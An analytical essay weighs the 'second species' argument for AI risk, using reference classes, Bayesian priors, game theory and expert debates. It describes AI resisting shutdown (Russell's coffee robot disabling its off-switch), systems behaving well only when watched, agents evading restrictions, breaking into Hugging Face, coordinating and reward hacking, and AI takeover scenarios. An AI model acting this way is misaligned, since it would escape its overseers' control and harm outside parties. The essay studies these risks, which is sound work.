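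In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the comparison to ask whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. He calls this the "gorilla problem". A reviewer of the book in The Next Web answered "probably not", given how much attention AI control was getting at the time.

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) is about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person. Ngo states the "second species" argument as four premises: people will build machines much more intelligent than themselves, the machines will pursue large-scale goals of their own, those goals will conflict with ours, and the machines will gain control of humanity's future. He claims only that there is a significant chance of all this unless people make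 a concerted effort to prevent it.

Ngo is most confident that people will build such machines and least confident that the machines will pursue large-scale goals. He points out that humans succeeded partly because of a relentless drive to survive, and worries that he may have been too quick to imagine machines with similar motives. Even if each of the four premises is more likely than not, all four together can be unlikely. For example, if their probabilities are 90, 60, 70 and 80 percent, each assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability of all four is about 30 percent.

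In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, and that human control over other species has limits and may not be best explained by intelligence. He thinks it matters more that people will be able to shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

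In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that AGI would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, "That's scary." He likes it as a quick way to convey the concern, but again warns that the logic is very far from airtight. His conclusion would also hold whether the chance of losing control of the future were 5 percent or 90 percent.

Ngo makes a similar point with an analogy of Russell's. If we received a message from space saying that aliens would land within a century, we might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but we should still prepare. This is a good reason to take AI seriously even if the second species argument is probably wrong, but it doesn't establish how likely the aliens are to be hostile.

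### Becoming dominant and being benign

Two separate probabilities determine how much danger a newcomer's dominance would pose:

P(a harmful dominant newcomer) = P(it becomes dominant) × P(it is not benign, if dominant)

Suppose one person thinks a highly capable machine has a 20 percent chance of becoming dominant and a 90 percent chance of treating people badly if it does. Another thinks it has a 90 percent chance of becoming dominant and a 20 percent chance of treating people badly if it does. Both put the overall danger at 18 percent, but proof that the machine would become dominant would raise the first person's estimate to 90 percent and the second person's only to 20 percent.

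Most objections to the second species argument are about how likely a new intelligence is to become dominant. Carlsmith's mice are one example. AI Impacts adds that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't obviously dominate them, and that a calculator does sums better than any human. These objections have some force because, as we saw earlier, intelligence looks necessary for human dominance but far from sufficient. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, complains that writers often assert that a capable machine would win a contest with humanity but give little detail about how.

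None of these objections shows how a machine would behave once it was dominant. For example, chimpanzees' failure to control mice is not evidence that they would have treated mice kindly if they had controlled them.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that AGI is highly unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans, even if its goals conflict with ours. The argument draws on evolutionary biology and game theory, which describe other ways powerful agents can coexist, including cooperating and deliberately avoiding each other. But these are patterns among agents that all have some power over one another. Two armed countries may trade because a war would badly damage both. Humans have never had to strike such a bargain with gorillas. If people kept enough power to make conflict damaging for a machine, the machine wouldn't be fully dominant. So the argument is better evidence that AI might not become dominant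 than that a dominant AI would be benign.

### A first attempt at numbers

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) made what he believed was the first attempt to collect reference classes for the risks of superhuman AI. He considered species that are much more intelligent than those around them, other threats of human extinction such as asteroids, past inventions, existing AI systems, and defective products such as cars and drugs. He also included governments and corporations, because they combine many people's minds and so are arguably more intelligent than any individual.

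From these classes he estimated that the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03 to 4 percent. He also estimated that AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of humans' current resources, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. He describes the results as rough priors and encourages readers to adjust them.

Neither estimate measures the chance that AI will be benign. People could survive and still lose their means of living or their say over the future, while Freitas-Groff points out that control by AI could in theory increase what humans are able to achieve. His two ranges are most useful for showing that, judging by these classes, AI is much more likely to control a large part of the world than to exterminate people.

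The averages for extinction are so far apart mainly because he calculated them in two ways. In his summary table, the average fifty-year chance of extinction is 3.75 percent with the ordinary (arithmetic) mean but only 0.03 percent with the geometric mean. The highest estimates largely determine the ordinary mean, while a single tiny estimate can greatly reduce the geometric mean. Suppose one reference class suggests a 50 percent chance and another suggests 1 in 900. The ordinary mean is about 25 percent. For the geometric mean, he first converts the chances to odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 899. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 30, or roughly 3 percent.

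He also had to decide how fast a machine would act, because humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna. One assumption was that a machine would work at the pace of a biological species and cause no extinctions in its first fifty years. The other was that its impact would depend on how many computations it performed, and that in fifty years it could match all the computation human brains have done so far. He gave the two assumptions equal weight for control of resources, which lowers the average share that a newly intelligent species would eventually control from 12 percent to 6 percent.

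Freitas-Groff gives most weight to the class of intelligent species, which he divides into humans, great apes, primates and mammals that people have introduced to new places. His summary gives an average fifty-year extinction rate of 6.69 percent for this class, but his detailed section on species gives 8.24 percent. The figures in the table below come from the detailed section and have no fifty-year limit.

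| What died out, or may do so | Loss under humans | Average per great ape species or genus | Average per primate species or genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34.1% | 4.26% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 15.9% | 1.99% | 0.04% |

Each row starts from the losses he attributes to humans. For the averages, he divided these by the eight living species of great ape, including humans, or by about 450 species of primate. In the row for genera, he divided by four genera of great apes or 72 of primates. He counted all the other apes and primates as zero because, as far as he could tell, none of them had caused any extinctions.

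### Candidates who never took office

Suppose eight people run for mayor, and the winner closes half of the town's libraries. On average, each candidate closed 6.25 percent of the libraries. That average would be a poor forecast of what the next mayor will do, because the seven losing candidates never had the power to close a library.

Dividing the megafauna losses by eight has the same problem. The result is the product of two numbers:

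6.25% = 1/8 × 50%

The 1/8 is the share of great ape species that became dominant, and the 50 percent is the loss under that one species. Dividing by 450 primate species instead changes the 1/8 to 1/450 but leaves the 50 percent unchanged. The division therefore reflects how often an intelligent species becomes dominant, not how a dominant species behaves. If we already assume that a machine will be dominant, the relevant figures are those in the column for humans rather than the averages.

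One in eight is an unreliable estimate even of the chance of dominance. It becomes one in four if we count genera instead of species, and would fall to about one in twenty or lower if we added the dozen or more extinct species of *Homo*. The list was also certain to include at least one dominant species, because humans drew it up. And most apes differ from the machines that worry Ngo, which would be better than humans at the tasks humans use to control the world.

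Introduced mammals might seem a better class of cases, because many species have reached many islands, often with abilities new to the local animals. Using the study of 220 islands discussed earlier, Freitas-Groff estimates that each introduced species of mammalian predator raises a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points, so five would raise it by about 3 points. He puts the increase at zero for introduced plant-eaters. The contrast suggests that the harm a newcomer does depends partly on its needs, since plant-eaters such as rabbits don't eat birds.

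But this average again includes newcomers that never gained much power over the local birds, unlike the black rats on Lord Howe Island. The islands also aren't fully independent cases, because many of the invasions were by rats and cats, which people usually brought, often while clearing the same islands for farms.

### Are humans a typical victim?

About half of megafauna species died out as humans spread. This would imply a 50 percent chance of humans dying out under a new dominant intelligence only if humans were like the rest of the megafauna in whatever determined which species survived.

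For example, suppose a storm sinks 50 of the 100 boats in a harbour, including all 45 dinghies but only 5 of the 55 trawlers. No boat faces the overall risk of 50 percent, because the risk is about 9 percent for a trawler and 100 percent for a dinghy.

The extinctions on land were just as uneven, with the largest animals by far the most likely to die out. A typical adult human is heavy enough to count as megafauna, but weight mattered mostly because large animals breed slowly and provide a lot of meat. Humans also breed slowly, but a machine wouldn't hunt them for food.

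Other differences could make humans safer or less safe than mammoths were. There are more than eight billion of us, on every continent, and we could recognise an attack and organise a defence. But we also control most of the land, energy and metals that a machine might want. It might also see humans as a threat, because people could try to switch it off or build a rival. Hunters had no such reason to kill every mammoth. We don't know which of these differences would matter most, so we can't simply adjust the 50 percent figure up or down.

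We also learn little from a survival rate about how the survivors live. Mountain gorillas, cattle and meat chickens all count as successes if we look only at extinction. But a future in which humans lived as gorillas do now, in a few reserves that someone else chose, would not be benign.

### One dominant species, one trial

Human dominance has harmed thousands of species. These cases amount to a single trial for predicting how dominant intelligences behave, because they all involve the same dominant species.

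Suppose a building's first caretaker has a key to every flat and burgles 40 of them. The residents have strong evidence that he is a thief, but they have observed only one caretaker, and the fortieth burglary tells them almost nothing new about how honest caretakers are in general. If they counted each burglary as a separate case, they would conclude that the next caretaker was almost certain to rob them.

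There is a standard way to estimate a frequency from so little evidence. Let *p* be the long-run share of dominant intelligences that are harmful, meaning not benign. Before looking at any cases, we need a prior for *p*. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. They act roughly like imaginary earlier observations, *a* of harmful cases and *b* of benign ones. After *n* real cases, of which *k* were harmful, the probability that the next one will be harmful is:

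P(next case is harmful) = (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

If we treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), then *a* and *b* are both 1, and one harmful case out of one gives (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 2/3. In his section on inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a different prior, with *a* and *b* both 0.5. This puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, which suits someone who suspects that dominant intelligences are nearly all harmful or nearly all benign. One case is then stronger evidence about the others, and the answer is (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 3/4.

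| Prior | Chance of harm before any case | Chance of harm after one harmful case |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | 50% | 67% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 75% |
| Beta(1, 9), an optimist's prior | 10% | 18% |
| Beta(9, 1), a pessimist's prior | 90% | 91% |

People who had no strong expectations should therefore become moderately worried, while a confident optimist can stay fairly optimistic. Even the uniform prior leaves a 25 percent chance that most dominant intelligences are benign. If someone mistakenly counted 1,000 harmed species as 1,000 trials, the same prior would give a 99.9 percent chance of harm.

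Freitas-Groff applies the same formula to inventions that might once have seemed capable of wiping out humanity. Because none has done so, *k* is 0 and the chance of extinction from the next one is 1/(2 + 2*n*), or 5 percent for nine kinds of threatening invention. A uniform prior would give 9 percent from the same history. He acknowledges that the estimate depends heavily on the prior, because nobody has ever observed a human extinction.

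We could enlarge the sample by adding earlier dominant organisms. Suppose we count cyanobacteria as harmful, and dinosaurs and ants as not harmful because we can't tie any mass extinction to either. With humans, that makes two harmful cases out of four, and the uniform prior gives a 50 percent chance of harm. If we add burrowing animals and land plants as harmful, the count becomes four out of six and the chance rises to 62.5 percent. These figures depend on disputed evidence about events hundreds of millions of years ago, so they are less solid than the larger sample makes them look. Most of these organisms also had no aims, and "not causing a mass extinction" is a much easier standard to meet than being benign.

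To estimate the overall danger, we have to multiply the chance that a dominant intelligence would do harm by the chance that it becomes dominant. Someone who put the chance of harm at 2/3 and the chance of dominance at one in eight would estimate the danger at about 8 percent. Someone who accepted the same chance of harm but thought a superhuman machine was almost certain to become dominant would estimate it at close to 67 percent. They could agree completely about what humans have done to other species and differ only on how likely the machine was to gain power.

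Carlsmith argues directly about machines instead of relying on a single past case. His argument has six premises: people will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan; they will have strong incentives to do so; systems with safe goals will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones; some systems will seek power; they will disempower nearly everyone; and this will be an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he estimated about a 5 percent chance that all this would happen by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. These numbers are his own judgements, not frequencies, but listing the premises makes it easier to see where someone else would disagree.

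### Extinct human relatives as the comparison

Some people think the closest parallel to humans facing advanced AI is other human species facing *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals needed much the same food and territory as modern humans, while elephants mostly did not. If machines competed with people for resources, the Neanderthals' fate might be a better guide than the mammoths'.

Freitas-Groff left this class out of his estimates. When a reader suggested it, he replied that the true rate was very unclear, but that perhaps one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo* had died out because of modern humans. That rate, 5.6 percent, is within the range he had already found for species in general. He thought climate change was the best-supported cause of most of these extinctions, and he didn't count a species as extinct for this purpose if it had merged into ours by interbreeding.

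The figure of one in 18 resembles the average over eight apes, because most of those 18 species never met modern humans, so their fate isn't evidence of how we treat our relatives. At least three others, the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*, were still alive when modern humans were spreading, and all three are now extinct. Counting only these three gives a loss of 100 percent instead of 5.6 percent.

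That is too pessimistic as an estimate of what modern humans did, since the cause is uncertain in every case. Some Neanderthal and Denisovan lineages also survive in living people through interbreeding, which humans could not do with a machine, at least in the ordinary biological sense. The three cases do make it harder to believe that similarity to the dominant species protects a species, but they all involve the same dominant species, so they still count as only one trial.

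### Reference-class tennis

Arguments like these can go on indefinitely. A sceptic mentions that chimpanzees don't control mice, a worried person answers with mammoths, the sceptic brings up pet dogs, and the worried person brings up Neanderthals. Critics call this "reference-class tennis" and complain that it leaves people relying on their intuitions, as they would have without any reference classes.

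Freitas-Groff thinks the complaint is informative but not very damaging. He says some reference classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of results can still suggest a reasonable range. The exercise also shows which classes someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his results, the more weight people give to humans' effect on animals, the more they should worry about AI.

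These cases are evidence about two separate probabilities. Chimpanzees and mice are evidence about whether a more intelligent species becomes dominant, while mammoths and dogs are evidence about what happens afterwards, so neither pair can refute the other. It is harder to choose between dogs and Neanderthals as a precedent for people, because both lived alongside the same dominant species, which kept dogs because it had a use for them. To choose, we would need to know what a machine would want from people, which we can't learn by counting more species.

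Other reference classes can mislead because they are too broad. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses species extinctions and events that killed a significant fraction of all people to estimate how rare catastrophes are. This is a sensible way to judge the general level of danger, but hardly any of the plagues, wars and asteroid impacts it covers involved a new dominant intelligence. A low rate of catastrophe over a period when no such intelligence appeared is weak evidence about what one would do.

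A deeper disagreement is about how far to trust past frequencies. Psychologists call forecasting from them the "outside view", and forecasting from the details of the case the "inside view". Someone renovating a kitchen might add up the time needed for each job and expect to finish in four weeks. If most of her neighbours' kitchens took ten, she should probably expect something closer to ten. Freitas-Groff cites a 1993 essay by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who thought the outside view much more likely to be realistic when people apply both with equal skill. He also cites research by Philip Tetlock, who found that the best forecasters usually start from a past frequency and then adjust it.

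Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, criticised the outside view as a "conversation-halter". Freitas-Groff says much of Yudkowsky's criticism targets people who use the outside view to end an argument. They can say that reference classes work even when they seem wrong, and then dismiss any reason to think the present case is different. Freitas-Groff replies that reference classes should start the conversation, and recommends adjusting the result afterwards.

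Both are right about different uses of the method. The kitchen forecast works because many neighbours have renovated similar kitchens and we know how long each took. We have only one case of a dominant intelligence, so a past frequency isn't enough to overrule a good argument about how a particular machine works. It can still help someone who has no starting estimate, or who would otherwise choose one because it felt right.

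An estimate that rests on a single case should also change easily in response to better evidence. Suppose someone puts the chance that a dominant AI would be harmful at 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. She then learns something about its design that is four times as likely if the AI is benign as if it is harmful. Her odds fall to 2 to 4, a chance of 1/3. Evidence about the machines themselves could therefore quickly outweigh the whole record of human dominance. So far it hasn't clearly done so in favour of a benign AI. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that experiments and observations have given some support to concerns about AI seeking power, though it calls this evidence "far from definitive".

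## What reasons are there to expect a built intelligence to behave differently?

People can shape the machines they build, as Carlsmith stressed, and gorillas had no such influence over humans. This is a real difference between the two cases, but the power to shape a machine protects people only if they use it well. Some people go too far and conclude from the difference that the fate of gorillas is no evidence about AI.

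### Breeding and training

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich compare the development of AI to the domestication of animals. They are answering the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, some kinds leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble their originals. AI systems arguably meet all three, since developers produce many models, keep the successful ones and reuse their features. Selection in the wild usually favours animals that look after themselves, so Hendrycks expects the most ruthless AI systems to outcompete the rest.

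Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same three conditions. A dog that attacks people rarely gets to breed, so many breeds have become gentle and obedient. The result depends on who does the selecting, and so far people have controlled which AI systems succeed. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, Boudry (2026) suggests that people have selected chatbots to be friendly to the point of obsequiousness.

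The two philosophers don't claim that a domesticated system is safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might want lethal machines. AI systems could also "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision, and selection might then favour the selfish traits that Hendrycks fears.

Breeders also get traits they never wanted, such as weak legs in chickens selected for fast growth. AI developers face a similar problem, because they don't program a model's aims directly. An aim here means only an outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about, as a chess program's moves tend to bring about checkmate. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers until the model does well on the tasks developers set, but the developers can't easily tell from the numbers why it does well. Two models could have different aims and still behave identically in every test.

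Suppose a shop takes on 100 trainees for a week and a manager watches them the whole time. Sixty are honest, thirty steal whenever they can, and ten steal only when nobody is looking. The manager catches and dismisses the thirty. The share of thieves falls from 40 percent to about 14 percent, but a second week of the same test will not reduce it further.

Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI system might similarly behave well just to get through selection. They answer that the system would already need selfish aims to hide them, so the argument may be circular. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, whose theory has to explain how selfishness builds up over many generations. It is less helpful if training produces an unwanted aim by accident, and Boudry and Friederich accept that they haven't ruled out other kinds of deception. People's control over training is therefore a reason for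 some optimism, but how much depends on how well they can test whether a system has good aims or only behaves well.

### Does a machine need a drive to dominate?

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Our ancestors were primates who used intelligence to gain rank, so we assume the two go together. But intelligence only helps an animal reach its goals. Natural selection supplied the goal of survival, and AI systems never went through natural selection.

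Zador and LeCun conclude from the behavior of other clever animals that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

A machine probably wouldn't inherit a primate's interest in rank. But humans didn't gain power over other species by wanting rank. A farmer who clears an orangutan's forest comes into conflict with the orangutan because he wants the land, not because he wants to outrank it.

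In an online exchange about the article, reproduced in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a 1 percent chance that a person will switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. The robot succeeds 99 percent of the time if it leaves the person alone and 100 percent of the time if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the best way to fetch coffee, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power.

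LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without safeguards, just as nobody sells cars without brakes. In this example, a fairly small penalty would be enough. Pressing the button raises the chance of coffee by only one percentage point, so any penalty worth more than a hundredth of a cup would outweigh the gain. But the penalty has to cover every harmful way of avoiding a shutdown. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that this was one of the things he was trying to avoid, because people would have lost control of the robot.

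LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, another version of Boudry's essay, generalises this, arguing that the goals of a properly designed AI system are conditional and that people control them from outside. That is a sensible design for a job that ends, but a system whose job is to make as much money as possible on the stock market never finishes.

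Companies do sometimes choose the wrong goal. LeCun cited Facebook's decision several years earlier to stop maximising clicks as an example of how people can correct a system. Russell took the same case as proof that people can give a very powerful system a bad objective. Both points are fair, but Facebook could correct the system only because its staff still controlled it. People couldn't count on being able to correct a dominant machine.

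Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, agrees with Russell that a machine could acquire a survival goal indirectly. He told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI*, 2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve what people asked of it. He had cited a chatbot that seemed to want to survive, but this evidence is weaker than his argument because the chatbot had been told that nothing else mattered and that it should pursue its goal at all costs.

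The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that LeCun and Russell should have debated how likely it is that seeking power would be a machine's best policy, or one that it would learn. This is a good criticism, because the coffee robot example shows that a machine can be dangerous without a drive to dominate, but not how many of the machines people might actually build would be dangerous.

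### Learning from human writing

Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, including a great deal about friendship, medical ethics and the wrongness of cruelty. They therefore start with far more knowledge of human values than an unrelated species would have. Developers then train them further, often using people's ratings of their answers, to encourage helpful behaviour and discourage harmful behaviour.

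The same writing also records conquest, slavery and factory farming, and many of its writers approved of them. A model trained on it could understand kindness without being kind, and might imitate the many stories in which machines turn on their makers.

Even a perfect copy of ordinary human values might not protect us, because most people put their own kind first, and a machine might regard other machines as its own kind. Developers would need to teach the machine concern for humans in particular, or for any creature that can suffer or make plans.

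A language model can explain in detail why people don't want to lose their homes. That is still a better starting point than early humans had, since they learned nothing from gorillas about what gorillas wanted.

### Mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference

The evolutionary argument for coexistence doesn't depend on how people design machines. It starts from cases like the gelada monkeys of Ethiopia, which let wolves wander among their young, and the wolves leave them alone. The leading explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, while the wolves keep other predators away. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimmers generally move away, and most people never think about plankton.

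One argument is that disasters are a tiny minority of all relationships between species, so an AI system with goals unlike ours would probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. Greater ability would make it easier for the system to destroy us, but also easier to trade with us or find its resources elsewhere.

The count is misleading because most of those species barely interact with each other. Suppose a dog in a town of 50,000 people has met five visitors and bitten three. It has left 99.994 percent of the town unharmed, but a sixth visitor should pay more attention to what happened to the first five. To predict how a dominant machine would treat humans, we similarly need cases in which the stronger side wanted something the weaker side had.

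Cooperation also lasts only while it is useful. People have good reason to look after honeybees, which pollinate crops. They once kept enormous numbers of working horses, but kept far fewer after they had tractors and lorries. We can't talk to ants or trade with them. Being able to talk to a machine would help us trade with it, but trade would not guarantee us a living. Suppose a person's work is worth $30 a day to a machine, and the land and energy that keep the person alive are worth $50 a day in some other use. A machine that seeks only the highest return would choose the other use.

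Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in Noema, give a more specific reason to expect cooperation. AI systems rely on people for electricity, raw materials, chips and repairs. The researchers compare this to humans' dependence on the plants that produce our oxygen, and think a superintelligent machine would recognise its dependence on us and try to preserve us. They concede that it might decide humans were unnecessary if the whole economy, from mines to chip factories, ran without human labour. But they expect full automation to take a long time, and think each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene.

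This is a strong argument about the near future, since a machine that killed the electricians who maintain it would soon stop working. But it applies only while the machine needs people, and even during that time dependence doesn't ensure good treatment. Humans depend on farmed hens for eggs and still treat them badly.

### The hawk–dove game

The hawk–dove game, used earlier to explain why animals avoid serious fights, also shows when restraint stops being an advantage. Two animals want the same piece of food. A "hawk" fights until it wins or is too badly hurt to continue, and a "dove" backs down if the other fights. Two doves share the food.

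Suppose the food is worth 10 points and a serious injury takes away 30. Two evenly matched hawks each have a 50 percent chance of gaining 10 points and a 50 percent chance of losing 30, for an average of −10 points. The table gives the average result for one animal, and for an animal strong enough to win 99 percent of its fights.

| Your choice | Opponent fights, even match | Opponent fights, you win 99% | Opponent backs down |
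|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Dove | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In an even match, neither choice is always better. A hawk does well among doves, but among hawks it is better to back down. If a share *p* of the population are hawks, the averages are:

hawk: −10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 20*p*

dove: 0 × *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 5*p*

These are equal when *p* is one third. Hawks do better than doves when they are rarer than that and worse when they are more common, so the population settles with two thirds of the animals playing dove. The risk of injury is enough to restrain them, even if none of them is kind.

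That restraint disappears when one side can win with little risk. The stronger animal in the table gets 9.6 instead of 0 by fighting an opponent that resists, and 10 instead of 5 by threatening one that doesn't, so it should play hawk either way. With these numbers, fighting a resisting opponent is better than backing down once the chance of winning exceeds 75 percent.

The weaker animal would lose 29.6 points on average by fighting, so it backs down and gets nothing. An observer would see hardly any violence. Peace between two very unequal sides may therefore simply mean that the weaker one has given up.

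Zador objected to the coffee robot example, arguing that people would retaliate. He was right that the threat of retaliation would deter a machine with a serious chance of losing, but it depends on people keeping enough power to do damage.

The game leaves out any benefit from cooperation. If sharing also brought the stronger side trade worth 6 points, it would get 11 by sharing and only 10 by taking everything. Concern for the weaker side could also lead it to share. So the game implies only that fear of a costly fight would no longer stop a dominant machine from taking all it could, and the machine might still have other reasons to share.

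### Is indifference benign?

Being ignored by a dominant species is safe only for species that don't need the same things it does. Plankton can usually survive our lack of interest because we don't need the water they live in for anything else, but gorillas are less safe because people can farm the land under their forest.

If a machine wanted land and energy, it would want things that humans also need. Suppose machines use 1 percent of a fixed electricity supply, and their use doubles every two years. After six years they use 8 percent, and most people barely notice. After twelve years they use 64 percent, and before the end of year fourteen they need more than the entire supply. The machines could be just as indifferent to people at the end as they were at the start.

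A machine could harm people even if its goal had nothing to do with them, because it could take resources they need. Go, for example, has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so a machine whose only goal was to master the game exhaustively would never run out of uses for more computers and power. It would be harmless only if something limited how much it used.

Butterick writes in *Domination* that a dominant AI system would feel no more towards humans than a tornado feels towards the houses it destroys. He is therefore not reassured by claims that such systems have no desires of their own, since they could dominate us without intending to. Land plants, for example, may have helped cause the late Devonian extinctions without any intention of doing so.

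An indifferent intelligence is therefore dangerous to those who depend on the same land and energy as it does. They might keep their lives and livelihoods for a long time, but they would have no say in how long.

### Mother and infant

Hinton thinks developers should make AI systems care about us. At a conference in August 2025, he predicted that intelligent AI systems would soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He argued against trying to dominate these systems and said developers should instead give them something like a maternal instinct, because a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expects most such systems to keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they wouldn't want us to die.

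The comparison is useful because a mother's care doesn't depend on the baby's strength or usefulness, so it would survive the change in power that undermines both trade and the fear of retaliation. LeCun thinks we are safe because machines lack a primate's instinct to dominate, but on Hinton's view safety also requires an instinct to care for us.

Natural selection gave mothers the instinct to care for their children because children carry their mothers' genes. No similar process would produce that instinct in a machine, so developers would have to create it through training, which leaves it uncertain what aims the machine will have. Hinton proposes building this instinct into machines, but the existence of loving mothers is not evidence that anyone knows how to do so.

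It's also unclear how much say people would have. A baby can get fed by crying, but its mother decides where it lives and when it goes to bed. Babies eventually grow up and make their own decisions, but humans might never get to. TechCentral.ie quotes Hinton as preferring "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. Being unable to fire the machine would be a serious drawback if it was wrong about what was good for us. The same article calls the metaphor sexist for assuming that care is feminine. Developers could avoid that problem by talking about parents, but they would still have to make a machine that cares about people.

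### A species or a technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of treating AI as a rival species. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but remained tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many of the limits on an AI system's power come from the people and institutions that decide how to use it. A system can't remove those limits just by improving its own design.

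This is a good objection to assuming that a more capable machine will automatically become dominant. Gorillas never ran early humans' institutions or supplied their food. But *AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI can affect society gradually, as earlier technologies did, without being a normal technology. A tool could gain independence as people hand over more decisions to it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what will come after the period they describe. If their forecast is right, people will stay in control, but the forecast doesn't cover how a machine would behave if people lost control.

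In 2026, several incidents gave evidence on whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, respect people outside those tasks. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that agents under evaluation at OpenAI got around their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI tools. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the case and found that the agents had coordinated with one another and acted in ways their evaluators had not intended. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the behaviour to extreme persistence and "reward hacking", or scoring well by unintended means, and warns against reading human emotions into it. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* notes that the agents didn't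 hesitate where a person with a conscience would have. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, but add that the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. The incidents show that current training doesn't reliably make agents respect outsiders. They don't show how often agents fail to do so, because uneventful runs rarely make the news. They are also only weak evidence about a dominant system, which doesn't exist yet and might be trained very differently. But OpenAI could stop these agents once it noticed what they were doing, and people might not be able to stop a dominant system with the same fault.
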